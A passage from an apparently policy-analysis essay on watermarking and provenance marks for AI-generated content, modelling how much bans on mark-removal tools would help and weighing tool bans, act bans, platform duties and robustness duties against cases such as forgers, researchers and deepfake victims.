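| All AI content, with careful platforms | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 72% |
| Deceptive fakes only | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

In the first scenario, generators mark 800 of every 1,000 pieces of AI content. Only 400 of those marks survive ordinary handling, and people deliberately strip 10% of the survivors, which leaves 360. A perfect ban on stripping would save the other 40. If platforms instead handled files carefully enough for 90% of marks to survive, 648 pieces would reach readers with their marks, 288 more than before, even if people still stripped 10%.

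The ban looks far better in the third scenario, because people who make deceptive fakes strip most of the marks they find. It raises the marked share from 5% to 25% if forgers who can't strip a mark publish the fake with the mark on it, but many would switch to a generator that doesn't mark. Out of 100 fakes, 50 start with a mark, and without a ban the makers of 40 of those would strip it. If a perfect ban led the makers of 30 of those 40 to switch generators, only 20 fakes would start with a mark. Ordinary handling would destroy half of those marks, so 10 marked fakes would reach readers, and the ban's gain would fall from 20 percentage points to 5.

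Because the shares are multiplied together, a ban would add more when marks are durable and very little when most uploads destroy them. With the same switching but 95% of marks surviving ordinary handling, the ban would raise the marked share of fakes from 9.5% to 19%, a gain of nearly ten points instead of five.

Even the value of *c* depends on which mark a platform looks for. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists the signals in test files from several commercial services. A picture from Meta's AI had an AI entry in its metadata but no Content Credentials, SynthID watermark or visible label, while a video from Google's Gemini had all of these. A platform that checked only for Content Credentials would miss the Meta picture, even though Meta had marked it.

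The formula also counts marks in files, not the notices people see. If platforms displayed only half of the surviving marks, the ban's gain in the first scenario would drop from four points to two. The U.S. Senate bill addresses this too, by requiring large platforms to clearly identify AI content whenever it carries a machine-readable mark. The formula also gives a fake seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by ten million. Weighting each piece by its views would make the result reflect harm more closely, but nobody has those figures either.

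### Five cases under five kinds of law

The five main legal designs are easier to compare on concrete cases. Here, a broad tool ban covers products that mainly remove marks, whatever the supplier intends. A narrower tool ban also requires an intent to deceive. The other three are an act ban on removing marks, a platform duty not to strip them, and a robustness duty on AI companies to make their marks hard to remove.

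| Case | Broad tool ban | Tool ban with deceptive intent | Act ban | Platform duty | Robustness duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free open-source remover | Illegal to offer, but copies remain | Probably legal | Legal to publish; its users break the ban | No effect | May stop it working |
| Paid removal site | Illegal | Illegal if a plaintiff can prove intent | Illegal if the site itself strips customers' files | No effect | May stop it working for a while |
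| Photo editor | Legal unless sold as a remover | Legal | Legal to sell; a user who crops out a label breaks the ban | No effect | Mark should survive ordinary edits |
| Researcher who publishes removal code | Illegal without an exemption for publishing | Legal | Publishing is legal; her tests need an exemption | No effect | Provider can use her results to improve the mark |
| Platform that drops metadata | No effect | No effect | Illegal only if knowing about a side effect is enough | Illegal | A watermark may survive the upload |

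Both tool bans work best against the paid site, which has to advertise and take payments. Under the narrower ban, the site's advertising may be evidence of deception if it promises that customers' pictures will pass as real photographs, but not if it only promises tidier slides.

Either ban would be hard to apply to some paid services. SC Media counts existing services for evading AI detection as part of the market that grew after Anthropic's announcement. Such a service can destroy a watermark by rewording a text to seem human, and never mention watermarks. Its owner could argue that removing marks is neither the service's main purpose nor what it advertises.

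Guillaume Meyer, who released a free tool for removing Claude's watermark, objects to the watermark on principle. Under the intent requirement, a plaintiff would struggle to prove that he released the tool to help anyone deceive, whereas a broad ban would cover him.

The duty to mark AI output might also apply to a watermark remover, in Europe as well as California. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026) reports an argument made to Business Insider that a remover that regenerates text with AI may have to mark the new text under EU law.

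The ban on the act of circumvention causes the most trouble for ordinary people. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* notes that under copyright law, breaking an access lock is a violation "even if the reason for the circumvention is perfectly legal." A ban on removing provenance marks that also ignored the reason would cover a teacher who crops an AI generator's logo off a slide. Requiring deceptive intent would protect the teacher, but a case against a real forger would then require proof of that intent.

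That proof may be hard to get. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined text watermarks, including a version of SynthID, as possible evidence in court. Every method failed standards for forensic admissibility in the configurations tested. Paraphrasing lowered the detection score even when the meaning stayed close to the original, though in some runs it raised the score. A plaintiff who has only the reworded text will struggle to show that someone removed a mark from it. The paid site is easier to pursue because a court can examine what it sells.

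Only the duty to preserve marks clearly applies to the platform, and it directly affects *h*. The duty doesn't help if a forger strips the mark before uploading the file, so it can complement a ban but not replace it.

The robustness duty is the only design with some effect in all five cases, because a stronger mark is harder to remove, whether by accident or on purpose. It also applies to companies that regulators can find. But the duty is vague. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that neither California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" nor the AI Act's "robust as far as this is technically feasible" comes with a numerical threshold. A single threshold wouldn't be enough anyway. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of one image watermark that survives cropping but not compression, and another that does the reverse. A regulator therefore has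 to specify which kinds of handling matter. Making a mark as durable as possible can also ruin the content, as with a visible label that covers the whole picture.

Slaughter and May explains that Article 50 also imposes duties only on systems, so the EU code asks companies that supply a generative model without a finished system around it to build in marking voluntarily. A forger who runs a bare model at home therefore starts with content that nobody was required to mark.

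### The case for a tool ban

Senator Mark Warner, who introduced the AI Labeling Act with Brian Schatz and John Curtis in June 2026, wants its "disclosure and anti-circumvention model" to become the global standard. The bill's supporters include the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and several consumer groups. The supporters quoted by Warner's office argue for labels and don't mention removal tools. In Europe, a joint letter, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI generated content across the EU* (2025), asked the EU to examine a ban on stripping provenance metadata or tampering with it.

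The best argument for banning removal tools is that a ban could stop people who would strip a mark if it took one tap but wouldn't look for a way to do it. It could discourage the makers of popular photo and video apps from adding a "remove AI label" button. The history of DVDs offers some support for this, since Apple and Microsoft kept film copying out of their free software. Makers of popular apps also have the most to lose from a lawsuit.

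Timing strengthens the argument. Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* describes a fake recording that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which the candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to boast about rigging the vote. It appeared during a 48-hour period in which politicians and news outlets were supposed to stay quiet. A forger who loses a day looking for a working remover might miss a window like that. (This would only have helped in Slovakia if the fake had carried a mark in the first place.)

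A ban can be worth having even if some forgers evade it. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that the realistic aim is to limit the spread of unlabeled content enough to preserve trust, rather than to detect all of it. Governments already make companies pay for marking systems, so it would be odd to let other companies openly sell ways to remove the marks. A ban that covers only suppliers who promote a tool for deception also places very little burden on honest people.

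### The case against a tool ban

Fábrega and colleagues make the most detailed case against removal bans. Seven of the 43 bills and laws they studied prohibit removing disclosures. They warn that such rules could criminalize everyday processing, such as compressing a picture or automatically cleaning up the spacing in a text, as well as research that tests how robust watermarks are. By their count, only an Ohio bill limited its ban to removal meant to conceal that AI had made the content. That seems a little harsh on the COPIED Act, also among the seven, which requires the removal to be knowing and to further an unfair or deceptive practice.

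The objection about everyday processing applies mainly to bans on the act of circumvention, and requiring intent would answer much of it. The objection about research applies to bans on circumvention tools too, unless an exemption also lets researchers publish their code.

Mike Masnick goes further in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) by questioning whether the marks are worth having. He thinks fears about deepfakes were largely overhyped and that people have rightly called out most AI-modified content. Like Meyer, he objects that a watermark reduces every use of AI to yes or no, and he expects most of the burden to fall on people who use the technology properly. A ban on removers would add to that burden by taking away the tools they could use to remove the marks.

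Masnick may be right about who bears the costs, but his confidence about deepfakes is hard to justify. The most successful fakes are never identified, so no count of failures includes them.

A mark would also fail to prevent some serious harm. Microsoft describes the case of Cara Hunter, a 24-year-old politician in Northern Ireland. Shortly before the 2022 election there, an AI-generated video that seemed to show her in a sexual act spread around the world, and strangers bombarded her with sexual and violent messages. A label might have helped her deny the video, but a sexual fake can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. Laws against making and sharing such videos address that harm far more directly than a ban on removing marks.

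The most damaging objection to a tool ban is that it is least effective against determined forgers, the people it most needs to stop. They can use an open generator, ask a general-purpose model to redraw the picture, or find old code. A doctoral student or a small software company is much more likely to obey. If the ban did reduce stripping, it might even help the remaining forgers. As stripped marks become rarer, people will more readily take an unmarked picture for a real one, and a fake from a generator that never marks its output would benefit from that trust. Edwards has a related worry that platforms might begin to treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful.

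Microsoft's paper recommends adding provenance information "first and foremost" to authentic media, an approach that could avoid part of this problem. A news photographer who wants people to believe a picture has good reason to keep its signed record, so there is much less deliberate stripping to prevent. Anyone who wants to pass off a fake then has to forge a record rather than delete one. A ban on forging tools would also affect fewer innocent people than a ban on removal tools.

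But forgery would become more valuable. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) urges policymakers to distinguish secure from insecure provenance information, and warns that people who trust a visible label may not check the stronger evidence behind it. A missing record would still prove nothing, because uploads delete genuine records. A forger could also still photograph an AI-generated picture with a camera that signs its images.
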